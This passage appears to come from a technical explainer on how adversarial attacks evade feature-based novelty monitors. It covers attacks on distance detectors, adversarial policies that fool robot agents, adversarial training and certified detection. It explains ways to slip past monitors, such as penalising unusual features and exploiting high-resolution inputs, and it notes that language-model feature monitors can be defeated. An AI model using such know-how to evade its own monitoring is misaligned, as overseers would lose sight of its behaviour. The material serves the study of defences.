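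The attack's success depended heavily on image size. CIFAR images have 32 × 32 pixels, and Fort enlarged them to 384 × 384 before the attack, which gave the attacker 144 times as many values to adjust. When Fort attacked the small images before enlarging them, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell only from 0.980 to 0.931, and that of relative distance from 0.971 to 0.901. An engineer could reduce the resolution of incoming images to make attacks harder, but this would also remove details the agent might need.

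Averaging the scores of two different networks also helped. In a test at 224 × 224 pixels, the attack reduced the AUROC of relative distance to 0.698 and 0.685 on the separate networks and to 0.786 on the pair. The attack targeted the average, so the attacker knew about both networks. Sabour and colleagues' results suggest one reason averaging helps. On average, 54 percent of the images they made for one network also fooled others, but the other networks usually did not confuse them with the guide.

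Fort's figures may overstate how robust these detectors are, since the attack was simple and took only 30 steps. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. Determined attackers can also defeat monitors that read the features of language models.

### Attacks that leave unusual features

An attacker who does not try to evade the monitor may still trigger it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. These opponents could only move their own bodies. They could not edit what the robots observed and did not know the robots' weights.

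Gleave and colleagues studied a game in which a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86 percent of the time, although it only lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The adversary had trained for less than 3 percent as long as the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary 99 percent of the time but did worse against a normal blocker. The adversary had therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, not by blocking well.

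The researchers then fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians to the features in the victims' networks during games against a normal opponent. Features from games against adversarial opponents were the least likely under this model. A monitor based on feature density could probably have warned the runner that something was wrong.

The same monitor would also have raised many unnecessary alarms, because density detected unfamiliar behaviour but could not reliably separate dangerous opponents from harmless ones. Opponents that moved at random produced features almost as unusual as the adversaries did, but they won less than 1 percent of the time in the blocking game and in sumo wrestling. In humanoid sumo, even some normal opponents produced features as unusual as the random ones did.

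The adversaries were also rewarded only for winning, so their training did not push them to keep the victim's features normal. An attacker who knew about a density monitor could add a penalty for unusual features, as Carlini and Wagner did for images. This would be harder without access to the victim's network, and Gleave and colleagues did not test whether an adversary trained with such a penalty could still win.

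### Training features to resist attacks

The most common defence is adversarial training. Instead of minimizing the error on each training image, the network minimizes the largest error that an attacker could cause with a small change:

minimize the average of max loss(x + d, y), over all changes d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

For each image x with label y, the training program first searches for the most damaging change d, then adjusts the network to classify the changed image as y. If the search takes seven steps, each update needs roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

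In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. In the ordinary model, they could bring an image's features close to those of an unrelated target image with a small change in pixels. In the adversarially trained model, the change had to be much larger than those used in training, and by then the altered image had begun to look like the target to people as well. The same was true when the target came from a class outside the training data.

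In these networks, a small feature distance is therefore better evidence that two images show similar things. A distance monitor depends on this, but the experiment measured feature matching, not the detection of novel inputs or errors. Adversarial training also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. Fort reports that Jiefeng Chen and colleagues have developed related training methods specifically for novelty detectors.

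Adversarial training can also make excessive invariance worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered an image's meaning. If training teaches a network to ignore every change of size 1 or less, the network will tend to ignore a change of size 0.8 even when it turns one digit into another. Choosing the size limit, ε, therefore means deciding in advance which changes never matter, and a single limit on pixel differences is a crude way to decide that.

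Training against known attackers has a similar weakness. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 percent. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had originally. It lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the extra training had at least forced the adversary to use physical contact instead of confusion.

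### Certified detection

A certified detector comes with a proof that no change up to a given size can hide a novel input. For nearest-neighbour distance, the proof can use the upper limit that methods such as SNGP place on how far features can move. If changing an input by ε moves its features by at most Mε, its distance to any stored vector can fall by at most Mε. A novel input with score s is therefore certain to set off the alarm if

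s − Mε > threshold

With s = 5, a threshold of 3, M = 10 and ε = 0.1, the attacked score is at least 4, so the alarm still sounds. With M = 100, the lower limit is −5, which is below the threshold, so the alarm might not sound.

M can be large in practice. In a network of ten residual blocks, each of which can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, M is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If an attacker changes every value in a 384 × 384 colour image by 1/255, the Euclidean size of the change is about 2.6. The certificate then holds only for images whose scores exceed the threshold by more than 58 × 2.6, or about 150. For a 32 × 32 image, the required margin is about 12.5. An actual attack might move the features much less than this limit, so it may fail even without a certificate.

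An engineer could lower the alarm threshold to cover more of the novel images, but more of the familiar images would then set it off. The engineer could also reduce M. If each block could stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.05, M would be about 1.6 and the margin for the large image about 4.2. But, as with SNGP, such a tight limit would probably lower accuracy. A small M also keeps the features of similar images close together, even when a small difference between the images requires a different action.

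A certificate covers only the kind of change its proof assumes. A certificate for pixel changes up to a small ε does not protect a robot against an opponent who lies down in front of it, because this can change the camera image by far more than ε.
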